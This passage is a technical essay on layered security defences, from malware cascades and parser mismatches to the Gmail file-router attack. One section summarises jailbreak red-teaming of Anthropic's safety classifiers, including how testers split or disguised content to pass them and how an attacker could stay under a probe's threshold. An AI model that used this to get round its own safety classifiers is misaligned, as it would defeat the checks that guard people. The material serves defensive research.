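In a cascade with an early exit for benign files, a malicious file that one layer misclassifies as benign skips the remaining layers. The product formula doesn't apply there because it assumes that the file has to get past every layer.

Suppose a static model blocks 90 per cent of malicious files, clears 4 per cent as benign and forwards the remaining 6 per cent to a sandbox, which misses half of them. The share that gets through is 4 + (6 × 0.5) = 7 per cent. If the static model could block files but not clear them, the other 10 per cent would all go to the sandbox, and half of those, 5 per cent, would get through.

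That small difference becomes large under attack. An attacker who can reliably push a file's score below the lower threshold gets every file through the cascade, because none of them reaches the sandbox. Without the early exit, the sandbox would still catch half of them. Improving the sandbox or adding more layers after the early exit would not help the cascade against this attacker.

When a learned model can clear files early, an attacker can bypass the later layers by making a malicious file score as sufficiently harmless. An early malicious verdict doesn't create this weakness, although it can block benign files. An allowlist also lets benign files exit early, but it is much harder to abuse because it matches exact fingerprints. Routing creates a similar dependence because the router determines which scanner receives a file, and Nasr and colleagues exploited this in Gmail.

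### Redundancy and diversity

Engineers have long used several components to guard against the failure of one. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) apply ideas from that work to defence against attackers. They use "redundancy" for copies of the same component and "diversity" for components that designers deliberately make different, though they acknowledge that the distinction is loose.

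The internet's 13 root name servers, which sit at the top of the system that translates names into network addresses, show how a shared flaw can undermine redundancy. A flood of traffic at one site leaves the others running. If an attacker has to guess a separate password for each server, breaking into all 13 takes 13 times the effort. But if all the servers have the same hidden flaw, breaking into the last takes hardly more work than breaking into the first. Two identical static models are an extreme case, because whatever gets past one also gets past the other. The second model's factor in the product of the layers' evasion probabilities is therefore 1.

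Littlewood and Strigini describe three ways to make failures less alike. Separation keeps components away from common causes of failure, for instance by running two intrusion detectors on different computers. Forced diversity means building the components differently, in the hope that they will have different weaknesses. Tailored diversity requires more knowledge, because the designer must find out which attacks one layer tends to miss and choose another layer that is strong against them.

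Their formula shows why this matters. Let θ_A(x) be the chance that detector A misses a particular attack x, and let Q_A be the average of that chance over all the attacks the defender faces. Define θ_B and Q_B in the same way for detector B. Then

P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It is zero if there is no such tendency and negative if each detector tends to be strong where the other is weak. Suppose half of all attacks use malicious documents and half use malicious programs, and three detectors have these invented miss rates:

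| | Documents | Programs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Detector B | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Detector C | 50% | 10% | 30% |

A and B together miss 1 per cent of documents (0.1 × 0.1) and 25 per cent of programs (0.5 × 0.5), an average of 13 per cent, while A and C together miss 5 per cent of each. If the detectors were independent, any pair would miss 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3). Even if C missed 60 per cent of documents and 20 per cent of programs, making it worse than B on its own, A and C together would miss an average of 8 per cent. The two detectors with the best individual results may therefore not make the best pair, and Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately for each category of attack.

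Littlewood and Strigini argue that probabilities still apply when attackers choose what they do, because the defender doesn't know which attack will come next. They concede that things change once an intruder discovers a hole, since others may then exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. The averages in the formula depend on how common each attack is, which attackers control. If they send only programs, A and B together miss 25 per cent instead of 13. A and C together still miss 5 per cent, so here tailored diversity also keeps attackers from benefiting by choosing the weaker category.

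The formula treats the two detectors as independent for any given attack, so any dependence between them comes from some attacks being harder than others for both. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) reports an earlier measurement consistent with this. Researchers tested a seven-layer defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules). Misses were positively correlated in all 15 measurable pairs of layers, with coefficients from 0.30 to 0.75, but almost all of the correlation disappeared when the researchers grouped the attacks by difficulty. Differences in difficulty help to explain why the layers fail together, but this doesn't protect the system, because an attacker can choose to send the difficult attacks.

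Building the layers separately doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson in which different people wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The paper also cites a recent study of programs written by different AI models, where a majority vote among five of them improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors.

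### Why attacks transfer from one layer to another

Ordinary malware can happen to be hard for two layers to detect. A transfer attack increases the dependence between their errors, because the attacker selects or alters a file to exploit a weakness that the models may share. If two classifiers learned from similar files and rely on the same features, a change that lowers one score will often lower the other. Files that evade one layer are then much more likely than ordinary malware to evade the next.

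Recent work on malware supports this explanation. *Phantomware* (2026) reports that attacks are more likely to transfer between detectors with similar models and training data. *REPLICANT* (2026) trained a program to choose how to alter malware. Its attacks had a lower maximum success rate when the target used different features than when it used a different type of model on the same features. Replacing one algorithm with another may therefore add less protection than examining a different aspect of the file.

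Attacks can still transfer between quite different systems. *PhantomCall* (2026) altered the pattern of calls between functions in malicious programs to fool learned detectors. In a sample of 5,029 altered programs, three commercial antivirus products each missed 14 to 18 per cent. The paper attributes the products' resistance to features that the alterations left alone, such as text strings and imported functions. These features provide real protection, but not enough to safely assume that the layers' errors are independent.

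*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) was an early test, in image recognition, of whether combining weak defences produces a strong one. The attacker had full knowledge of three defences, each a combination of weaker ones. One was feature squeezing, which compares a classifier's output on an image with its output on simplified copies. Its inventors had reported a detection accuracy of 99.74 per cent on handwritten digits against attackers who didn't know about it. He and colleagues produced a successful attack for every image they tried. On the digits, defeating the combined defence took changes 23.3 per cent larger than defeating its strongest component alone. On small colour photographs, defeating the combination took smaller changes than defeating that component.

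They also combined three detectors that were not designed to work together. One learned to distinguish altered images from originals, another did the same using the image classifier's inner layers, and a density detector looked for unusual values in the classifier's final hidden layer. The system rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. The average change needed to fool the classifier, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values, rose from 0.11 without the detectors to 0.18 with all three, which was still too small for people to see.

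The researchers then attacked each detector separately and tried the resulting images on the others. Images built to fool either of the two trained detectors also fooled the density detector more than 90 per cent of the time, but images built to fool the density detector fooled the trained detectors only 21 and 18 per cent of the time. Adding the density detector to either trained detector therefore did little to stop an attacker who had already beaten that stronger detector.

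These results are nearly a decade old and come from images, which, unlike malware, don't have to run as programs after the attacker changes them. *ATHENA* (2020) also disputed the general conclusion, arguing that a few weak defences are unlikely to work against every attacker, but that those in a large and diverse collection can complement one another. The lasting contribution of the 2017 work is its method of testing the whole combination against an attacker who knows about it.

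In network security, De Lucia and Cotton propose using a different set of features at each layer. They started with a classifier for network scanning, in which an intruder contacts many ports (numbered connection points) to find services to attack. The classifier used the proportions of different kinds of traffic and of failed connections. It made no errors on a small test set, but when the researchers altered all 57 scanning examples, it missed every one. Accuracy fell to 47 per cent, because the classifier still labelled the 51 benign examples correctly. Their additional classifier uses the number of ports a computer contacts and which ports they are. An attacker can fairly easily change proportions by adding harmless traffic, but contacting fewer ports means finding fewer services to attack. This is a good reason to choose features that an attacker can change only by giving up part of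 the attack.

### OBELISK without attackers

OBELISK, the open imitation of a commercial detector, lets researchers measure these effects in a whole pipeline. It develops an idea from *SLIFER* (2024), which arranged the same three kinds of layer in the same order. Ponte and colleagues used an allowlist of 2,648 Windows system files and 236 public signatures for known malware, keeping only signatures that raised no false alarms on the training files. The static model combines a thousand decision trees. The behavioural model, a transformer (the type of neural network used in modern language models), reads the emulator's record of what a program did.

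They compared four versions, which differ in whether the static model can clear files and in how much data the models learn from:

| Version | Can the static model clear a file? | Static model learns from | Behavioural model learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | All 100,212 files | All 67,611 usable records |
| OBV1 | Yes | All 100,212 files | All 67,611 usable records |
| OBV2 | Yes | 79,319 files that signatures did not settle | All 67,611 usable records |
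| OBV3 | Yes | 79,319 files that signatures did not settle | Only records of files that the static model finds uncertain |

The last three versions use the two thresholds described earlier, δ and 1 − δ. Ponte and colleagues tried twelve values of δ, from 0.0001 to about 0.037. A larger δ settles more files early and shrinks the training set for OBV3's behavioural model, from 59,461 records at the smallest value to 3,373 at the largest. The three versions at twelve values each, plus the standard version, made 37 systems. The researchers adjusted all of them to a false-positive rate of about 1 per cent.

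On ordinary files, filtering worked very well. OBV3 was the fastest version to train, and with the largest δ it still caught about 96 per cent of malware. The standard version took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as most others, because its static model could not clear benign programs early.

Sending more files to the slow final layer reduced detection, because its behavioural model was less accurate than the static model. In the filtered systems, the static model settled about 80 per cent of the test files, and signatures correctly settled about 13 per cent, with a negligible number of false alarms. The final layer therefore affected ordinary results less than its position and running time might suggest.

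### OBELISK under attack

Ponte and colleagues then considered four attackers with different knowledge. One knew nothing about the system's components, one had the signatures, one had the static model, and one had both. This range is realistic, since the first two layers often run on customers' computers. Attackers without OBELISK's static model substituted a public one of the same general kind. None of the attackers knew the thresholds.

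The attackers started from 700 malicious programs, 100 from each of seven families. They added material that never runs, either by inserting content from benign programs or by appending bytes to the end of the file, so the programs kept their original behaviour. An attack counted as successful if at least one altered version of a program got past the whole system. This is a stricter test for the defence than the average success of a single method.

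Attacks transferred to the complete system more often as the attacker's knowledge increased. The signatures mattered most in the standard version. They stopped about 75 per cent of attacks when the attacker didn't know them, but only about 25 per cent when the attacker did. Content copied from a benign program can happen to match a signature, and an attacker who has the list can leave that content out. So a change that fools the static model can cause another layer to detect the file, mainly when the attacker doesn't know what that layer looks for.

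The standard version was the most robust against almost every attacker, and it tied with the best of the others against the one who had only the static model. OBV1 and OBV2 came next, and OBV3 was the weakest. The OBV versions were weaker for two reasons. An early exit lets an attacker defeat the whole pipeline by fooling the static model alone, and a larger δ allows higher scores to count as benign. Training on less data also weakens the models themselves. With the largest δ, OBV3's behavioural model stopped almost none of the attacks that had passed the first two layers. Its factor in the product was therefore close to 1, even though the system caught 96 per cent of ordinary malware.

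The filtered systems were most robust at δ values of about 0.003 to 0.005, and less robust at smaller ones. One likely reason is that δ controls both thresholds. At 0.0001, the static model clears very few files, but it can block only those it scores at 0.9999 or higher. The weaker behavioural model then decides on many of the malicious files. A designer could set the thresholds separately, making it hard to clear a file and easier to block one. The standard version is the extreme case, in which the static model never clears a file.

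The attacks also slowed the system, even when they failed. Larger files took longer to process, and files that got past the first two layers needed several seconds of emulation. Response times measured on ordinary files therefore underestimate how long the system takes under attack.

Ponte and colleagues recommend the standard version where robustness matters most and a delay of several seconds is acceptable. They recommend OBV1 with δ at about 0.003 for an organisation with plenty of computing power for training but little time to examine each file. OBV3 with the largest δ suits an organisation with little computing power and little time, provided it accepts weaker protection. An organisation that judged the systems only by their detection on ordinary files, the computation needed for training and their speed would choose this last one without knowing how badly it performs under attack.

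These experiments probably overestimate robustness. The attackers never tried to fool the behavioural model directly or adjusted their files using verdicts from the complete system. The researchers also left out test files that failed during processing, which is significant because more than a fifth of the training files failed to produce a usable emulator report. The comparison between versions is more reliable than any estimate of how a commercial product would perform, although a better behavioural model could change the result.

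### Classifiers that guard AI models

AI developers use similar layers to stop people from obtaining dangerous information, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. Here the malicious input is a request, and the attacker succeeds if the model gives a useful answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two generations of its design.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a model guarded by two classifiers, one that examines the user's input and one that examines the output as the model writes it. Both are language models trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, and either can block the exchange. The guarded model is a third layer, because its ordinary training teaches it to refuse harmful requests.

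The researchers measured what each layer contributed on a random sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the system. With only the model's own training, about 14 per cent of these attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2 per cent, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The input classifier missed about one in seven of the attacks that the model's training had not stopped, and the output classifier missed one in four of those that remained. These are the conditional rates that the product formula requires, and 0.14 × 0.14 × 0.25 is about 0.005. They are averages over all the sampled prompts, though, and many of those prompts may have been weak attacks.

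Anthropic also offered up to 15,000 dollars for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would work on nearly all harmful questions in a field. About 183 people took part, spending more than 3,000 hours on ten target questions. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would provide. But the prototype they attacked refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues later built a version that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 per cent. In automated tests with questions about chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to less than 5 per cent. The 3,000 hours of human testing were spent on the prototype, and human testers did not specifically target the later version with the low refusal rate.

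One report from the bounty programme looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the output, but a programming error let the model continue for up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) before it stopped. The harm occurred despite the correct label, as it can when nobody acts on an alert.

Testers got past the earlier pair of classifiers by splitting or disguising harmful content so that it looked innocent to a classifier examining only one side of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which evaluates the output together with the input. Testers found serious weaknesses in this single layer at about half the rate they had in the previous two. The added context may not explain the whole improvement, because the new classifier also used a larger model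 to check outputs.

The exchange classifier needed 50 per cent more computation than the earlier pair, so the researchers turned it into a cascade. A small classifier examined every exchange and sent about 10 per cent to a larger one for the decision. In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the guarded model's internal activations. The model produces these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with roughly equal weight.

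Cunningham and colleagues compared all four systems. They counted a weakness as high-risk if one attack obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions:

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk weaknesses found | Testers' attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
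| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cascade accounts for only part of the 5.4-fold drop in compute between the second and third rows, because replacing the exchange classifier with its newer version had already cut compute by a factor of three. The tests also found too few weaknesses to rank the last three systems. At the two-stage cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced fewer than two weaknesses on average, so finding one is unsurprising. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the target questions and payments changed between some of them.

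Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. Testers in the bounty programme found none for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

There is some evidence that the probe adds diversity. On the testers' jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores correlated with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute. The probe and the classifiers were trained on the same kind of examples, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. The probe receives the guarded model's activations, while the classifiers receive the text.

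In the final cascade, the probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, and the system refuses 0.05 per cent. False alarms are rare because the system blocks an innocent exchange only if it gets a high score from the probe and then a high combined score. The other 94.5 per cent of traffic never reaches the separate classifier. An attacker can therefore avoid the second stage by keeping the probe's score low, and the same kind of early exit weakened OBELISK.

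Two differences make the exit less dangerous here. The probe keeps scoring while the model writes, so an exchange that looks harmless at first can still go to the second stage later. The cascade's first threshold is also low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks, and the second stage clears the false alarms. But the human testers did not have the probe's parameters, while two of OBELISK's four attackers had its static model. Anthropic's results therefore do not show how well the cascade would withstand an attacker who could calculate the probe's score and work directly to lower it.

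## Attacks on the steps that feed the classifier

Earlier steps in the pipeline identify the type of a file or network connection, unpack it and select the parts that the classifier examines. The computer under attack later does its own unpacking. The classifier labels the output of the earlier steps, but the harm depends on how the target computer interprets the input. If an attacker finds an input that the pipeline and the target interpret differently, the classifier can correctly label what it received and still let the attack through.

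### Two readings of the same traffic

The idea of attacking these steps is older than most learned detectors. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) examined network monitors, which copy passing traffic and search it for text typical of known attacks. Computers send data in small packets, and the recipient puts them back in order. The monitor has to do the same from another point on the network, so it has to predict which packets the recipient will accept.

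Suppose the monitor searches for the word ATTACK, and the attacker sends one letter per packet. If the attacker adds an X that the monitor accepts but the recipient discards, the monitor reads ATXTACK while the recipient reads ATTACK. Ptacek and Newsham call this insertion. If the recipient instead accepts a packet that the monitor discards, the monitor may read only ATTCK. They call this evasion, a narrower use of the word than is common now. Making the monitor stricter about which packets it accepts reduces insertion but makes evasion easier, so the monitor has to be exactly as strict as the recipient to prevent both.

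That is difficult because recipients differ. When two fragments of a packet overlapped, Windows NT and Solaris always kept the older data, while Linux and several other systems sometimes kept the newer. The same fragments could therefore spell ATTACK on one computer and ATTACH on another. Packets also expire after passing through a set number of routers, so some reach the monitor but not the recipient. To resolve these cases, the monitor needs information about the network's layout and each machine's operating system, in addition to the traffic.

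Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial monitors by sending a well-known web server attack to a real computer, where they could check whether the complete request had arrived. All four products were vulnerable to each kind of attack. These monitors searched for fixed text, but a learned model would have the same problem if its input came from the same faulty reconstruction.

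### Files that antivirus products misread

*Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (Jana and Shmatikov, 2012) describes similar mismatches in antivirus software. Jana and Shmatikov took simple viruses that the products already recognised and changed only the metadata, the parts of a file that describe its type and structure. They counted an attack as successful if a product detected the original file but not the altered one, and an ordinary application could still open or run the altered file. They found 45 such attacks, and all 36 products they tested were vulnerable to some of them.

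Jana and Shmatikov describe chameleon attacks, which make the detector mistake one file type for another. ClamAV, an open-source scanner, identified many file types by characteristic bytes and stopped at the first match. It did not scan certain audio and video formats because no major viruses affected them. In one attack, Jana and Shmatikov put the characteristic bytes of a video file in front of an archive that contained an infected program. ClamAV treated the archive as a video and skipped it, but the unpacking program ignored the extra bytes and extracted the infected program.

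Werewolf attacks leave the file's type alone but make the detector misread its structure. In one, an archive held a clean file followed by an infected one, each with a header that gave its length and a checksum (a number for detecting errors). The first header gave a false length that pointed past the start of the second. Most products ignored the checksum, followed the false length and missed the infected file. The unpacking program detected the wrong checksum, skipped the header and searched for the next one. Ignoring the checksum seems sensible, because a damaged archive can still contain a virus, but it made these products read the archive differently from the unpacking program. Thirty-five of the 36 products failed this test.

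Keeping the scanners' code secret gave little protection. Jana and Shmatikov wrote software that changed one header field at a time in a harmless file and checked whether the file's usual application still accepted it. If it did, the software made the same change to an infected file and submitted that file to the scanners. The researchers found exploitable errors in 21 products this way, without access to their source code. Three of the 45 attacks also got past Gmail's scanner, although the researchers did not know which product Gmail used.

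Two programs within the same operating system can also interpret a file differently. Panakkal (2014) describes how Android verified an app's digital signature with one program and unpacked the app with another. Because the two handled the package differently, specially crafted apps containing trojans passed verification.

These products are old, and their makers have had time to fix the individual errors. In the more recent Gmail study, the step that misread the file was itself a learned model.

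### Why Gmail's router was worth attacking

At Gmail's scale of billions of messages a day, sending each attachment to a scanner that specialises in its file type saves time and improves accuracy, but only if the router identifies the type correctly. Traditional tools identify the type by looking for characteristic bytes, often at the start of the file. An attacker can exploit differences between these tools' rules and those of the application that opens the file.

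Google reported that Magika, its neural network for identifying file types, improved on the earlier rules by 12 per cent on ordinary files. The measure was F1 score, which combines the share of the model's identifications that are correct with the share of files of each type that it finds. Switching to Magika also sent 11 per cent more files to specialised AI document scanners. Magika's developers warned that they had not designed it to withstand attacks, and invited other researchers to attack it. Gmail nevertheless added Magika to its existing file-type checks, and so came to depend on the model's robustness for some file types.

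If a share q of malicious PDFs goes to the wrong scanner, the overall miss rate is

(1 − q) × m_right + q × m_wrong,

where m_right and m_wrong are the miss rates of the right and wrong scanners. Suppose the PDF scanner misses 10 per cent of malicious PDFs, while a scanner for Windows programs misses 90 per cent of them (these numbers are invented). If the router makes a mistake on 1 per cent of ordinary files, the system misses 10.8 per cent. If an attacker can make it misroute 90 per cent, the system misses 82 per cent, even though neither scanner has become worse at its job.

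An attacker who tricks the router into sending a malicious PDF to the wrong scanner doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner, which may be a sophisticated model whose details are secret. The attack succeeds if the file also gets past the signatures and the wrong scanner doesn't recognise it. Improving the PDF scanner doesn't stop this attack because the file never reaches it, just as improving the later stages of a cascade doesn't help with files that exit early.

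The router was also unusually easy to study because Gmail used the same model parameters as the public version of Magika. Nasr and colleagues suspected this and confirmed it by sending several samples through Gmail, so they could calculate the production model's gradients on their own computers.

### Changing five bytes, or thirteen

Magika reads three samples from a file, totalling only 1,536 bytes, and nothing else in the file affects its output. Changing five of those bytes alters about 0.3 per cent of what the model examines, even in a document of several megabytes. Nasr and colleagues note that attacks on other learned models need changes of a similar relative size.

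The researchers adapted an algorithm that two of them had helped develop, which finds text that makes language models ignore their safety training. The adapted version uses the gradient to find the bytes that most influence the model's answer, tries different values for them and keeps the change that most favours a wrong answer. It then repeats the process on the altered file.

The first experiment tested the model in isolation. The researchers ignored whether the altered files would still open, and some of the changes would have destroyed the file. They used 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types that Magika supported. Changing fewer than three bytes could make Magika misclassify more than half of the files, and changing five was enough for 90 per cent.

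The second experiment required the files to remain valid. A PDF normally needs certain bytes at the start so that the operating system recognises it, and the PDF reader must be able to parse the rest. The researchers therefore changed only "blind spots", places where a program tolerates arbitrary data, such as comments in PDFs and JavaScript, text fields in images and file names inside ZIP archives. They tested seven common formats, including Word and Excel documents and Linux programs.

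With this restriction, changing 13 bytes was enough for a 90 per cent success rate in all seven formats, and with more changes every attack succeeded. Office documents needed the most changes. The increase from five to 13 bytes is only a rough estimate of how many extra bytes are needed to keep a file working, because the two experiments covered different file types. The increase is still small compared with the space available, since the researchers could make room for more than 1,000 changeable bytes near the start of a file in most common binary formats.

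Both success rates are for Magika, not Gmail's defence as a whole. The researchers checked that the malicious functions still worked in the files from their Gmail demonstration, but did not check this for every format.

### One malicious PDF through Gmail

To show that misrouting could defeat the whole pipeline, Nasr and colleagues sent one malicious PDF between two accounts they controlled, with the Gmail team's permission. Gmail delivered it. This result is stronger evidence than an attack on a separate copy of the model would be, but it depended on several favourable conditions.

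Gmail also uses the file extension. It immediately blocked a file called sample.exe and appeared to send any file ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner, regardless of Magika's output. The researchers therefore removed the extension. They also altered the file to fool traditional type-detection tools and chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not already detect, so that signature matching would not stop it.

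The last choice makes the result harder to interpret. Nasr and colleagues say that without the alterations, Gmail would send such a file to the correct scanner and detect it, but they give no separate result for the unaltered PDF. A sample that popular scanners missed might also have got past Gmail's PDF scanner, even without misrouting. Sending the original and altered versions under otherwise identical conditions would have shown whether the misrouting was necessary.

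The recipient also has to open a file with no extension. On Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, the altered PDF still opened in the normal viewer. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to add the extension back, which could make them suspicious. The demonstration delivered a single file, so it shows that end-to-end evasion was possible but not how often it would work.

### Defending the router

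Google could have kept the public model and trained a new one for Gmail. Training involves random choices, so a new random seed produces different parameters even with the same design and similar data. An attacker would then need a transfer attack.

Nasr and colleagues tested an attacker who had Magika's design and training code, plus a large collection of files similar to Google's. With one substitute model and ten changed bytes, only 35 per cent of attacks worked on the production model. But an attacker can train several substitutes and look for changes that fool all of them, because such changes are more likely to work on a model the attacker has never seen. With enough substitutes, this was almost as effective as attacking the production model directly.

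Other differences between the public and private models gave similarly limited protection. Changing the neural network's design reduced transfer, but an attacker could recover some of the loss by training substitutes with varied designs. Reading bytes from slightly different, secret positions in the file helped against a single substitute, but an attacker with up to 4,096 substitutes, each reading different positions, could still succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. The attacker could reduce that work by sending probe files to learn which positions the production model read.

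The researchers also tried adversarial training, which adds altered files to the training data with their correct labels. It worked against attacks that made changes no larger than those in the training data, but attacks that made larger changes succeeded almost every time. Training against ten-byte changes reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99 to 97 per cent, and training against 15-byte changes reduced it to below 90 per cent. At Gmail's scale, even the smaller drop would misdirect a huge number of attachments.

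The defence they chose scrambles the input with a secret key before the model reads it. It is based on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that substitutes and mixes bytes in blocks of 16 over repeated rounds. Full encryption would hide the patterns that distinguish file types, so the defence applies only one round. The model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. An attacker without the key cannot easily predict how changing a byte will affect the scrambled input.

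In the test, the attacker trained 512 substitutes with different keys and looked for changes that fooled them all. Even then, attacks that changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20 per cent of the time. The extra round takes less than a microsecond per file. Google deployed this defence in Gmail, and Nasr and colleagues report that none of their attacks still works against the deployed system.

The improvement is large, but changing 50 bytes is less difficult for an attacker than it sounds, since they fit easily into a comment. The researchers also found that changing many bytes at random can make the defended model fail. Someone with the key could attack the model directly, and someone who could test many files on the real system might succeed without it. If each new version of a file had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the attacker would need five attempts on average.

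In the invented PDF example, reducing the misrouted share from 90 to 20 per cent lowers the overall miss rate from 82 to 26 per cent. A perfect router would lower it to 10 per cent, the PDF scanner's own miss rate. This fits the researchers' stated aim of making the router stronger than other parts of the defence rather than impossible to fool.

### Should Google have published the model?

Publishing Magika gave attackers the exact parameters of a model that Gmail relied on, and the direct attack depended on having them. Nasr and colleagues argue that publication also let security researchers study a realistic system and develop a better defence. They released the code for the defence but not for the attack.

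Their study is only limited evidence that openness helps, because the team included several of Magika's developers, and Google could have organised much the same test with a secret model. But the researchers might have had less reason to attack a component whose details outsiders could not examine, and Jana and Shmatikov's results suggest that secrecy alone would not have protected it for long.

The keyed defence lets Google publish the design and a working model while keeping the production key and parameters private. According to Nasr and colleagues, the public version gives an attacker no advantage in crafting successful attacks. That conclusion covers the transfer attacks they tested, and they accept that attacks built on unrelated models might still work. Keeping a key secret is also more practical than keeping a whole design secret, because Google can replace a leaked key, though it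 would have to retrain the model.

### When the altered program has to run

The Gmail attack changed parts of a file that have no effect when someone opens it. To fool a behavioural detector, the attacker has to change the recorded behaviour without stopping the program from doing harm.

Pierazzi and colleagues formally state their four conditions for an altered file. Let z be the original malicious file, T a series of changes, φ the feature mapping and f the classifier. The attacker wants f to classify φ(T(z)) as benign. The changes must be possible in a real file, and T(z) must look plausible to a person. Preserved behaviour means that z and T(z) give the same results on a chosen set of tests. Robustness to preprocessing means that A(T(z)) = T(z) for each cleaning step A that the defender is likely to use.

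The definition of preserved behaviour uses a set of tests because no general method can prove that two programs always behave alike. The strength of the definition therefore depends on those tests.

Windows programs contain a list of the system functions they import, which many static detectors use as evidence of what a program does. *Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that adds names to this list and leaves the existing imports in place. Adding 20 imports reduced the recall of the researchers' own detector from 87.5 to 30 per cent. On VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, the number of products that flagged the altered files fell by an average of 54.5 per cent.

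The two readings differ here too, because the detector treats the import list as a sign of what the program will do, but a program need not use everything it imports. Dautartas and colleagues say that adding imports preserves the malware's function "by design". That is plausible, though an added import can prevent a program from starting if the victim's version of Windows lacks the function. They themselves distinguish a valid file from one that runs, and both from one that still carries out its malicious actions.

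A stricter test is to run the altered program. Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) did this in *Tarallo*, against detectors that read a program's sequence of API calls, the requests it makes to Windows to open files, create connections and so on. The attack only adds calls, because removing one could break the malware. It uses the detector's gradient to choose where an extra call would have the most effect and which harmless call to insert there.

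When the researchers altered only the recorded call sequences, at least 97 per cent of the altered sequences fooled the detector, even when the added calls were limited to 20 per cent of the original length. On one collection of malware, an average of 27 extra calls was enough, compared with 202 for an earlier method. These attacks were in the feature space, so the researchers still had to build a program that would produce the altered sequence.

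The main obstacle was that the same program can behave differently each time it runs. The order of its calls may depend on the network, the timing of other processes or deliberate randomness in the malware. If the attacker plans an extra call for one sequence and the next run differs, the call may appear in the wrong place or not at all. In the earlier notation, the detector's reading D(x) can change between runs of the same file.

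Tarallo therefore begins by running each program five times. One strategy plans the extra calls for the longest recorded call sequence. The other finds changes that work on one sequence, applies them to the remaining four and continues until the detector labels all five as benign. Tarallo then modifies the program's machine code to make the extra calls, and the researchers run the modified program five more times in a sandbox. A run counts as a success only if the detector labels its new sequence benign.

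The table gives the results when the attack could use any suitable call that the program already imported:

| Maximum increase in calls | Success when planning for the longest sequence | Success when planning for all five |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 249 of 416 runs (60%) | 629 of 723 runs (87%) |
| 20% | 455 of 800 runs (57%) | 837 of 1,120 runs (75%) |
| 120% | 806 of 1,414 runs (57%) | 1,018 of 1,571 runs (65%) |

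Planning for several possible runs clearly helped. Digregorio and colleagues report a success rate of "up to 99%", but that figure comes from 72 successes in 73 runs in the most restricted setting, where each program could add only a few kinds of call. A range of 57 to 87 per cent summarises the results better. Raising the limit on extra calls did not increase the success rate, partly because a plan with many additions is easier to disrupt. The number of runs also rises with the limit, apparently because the attack could then find a solution for more programs. If so, the percentages leave out programs for which it found none.

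The researchers then tried the altered programs on a second detector, whose design and parameters the attack had not used. The attack evaded it in 47 to 63 per cent of runs, depending on the strategy and threshold. This detector could not reliably identify the original malware at the threshold its designers recommended, so the researchers lowered the threshold, which raised the false-positive rate to between 10 and 32.5 per cent. No SOC could use a detector with so many false alarms, so this result provides little evidence about attacks on a deployed product.

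Digregorio and colleagues tested whether the altered programs kept their behaviour by running each original and altered program five times and comparing their calls. An altered program passed if every call that appeared in all the original's runs also appeared in at least one of its own, and 89 per cent passed. The researchers call this a lower bound on the share that kept their behaviour, because random variation could make a working program fail. But a broken program could also pass, for instance if it made the right calls in different runs without completing the attack in any of them.

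End-to-end evasion requires an altered program to evade the detector and still work, but the study does not report how many programs do both. Suppose 87 per cent of altered programs evade the detector and 11 per cent of all altered programs no longer work. If every broken program is among those that evade, only 76 per cent do both.

Tarallo provides much better evidence than an altered list of features would, because the researchers built the programs and ran them again. However, it hardly tests whether the attack survives preprocessing. A defender might remove calls that have no effect before scoring the sequence, which Digregorio and colleagues suggest as future work. The attack would then need extra calls that the defender could not recognise as useless.

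### Would a better parser or router close the gap?

All these attacks arguably exploit poor engineering. If the detector read each file exactly as the victim's computer does, and the router always identified the file's type correctly, the attacker would have to fool the classifier meant for that type. Sharing code can remove some mismatches. Two of Jana and Shmatikov's attacks on compressed files failed against ClamAV because it used essentially the same parsing code as the program that unpacked the files.

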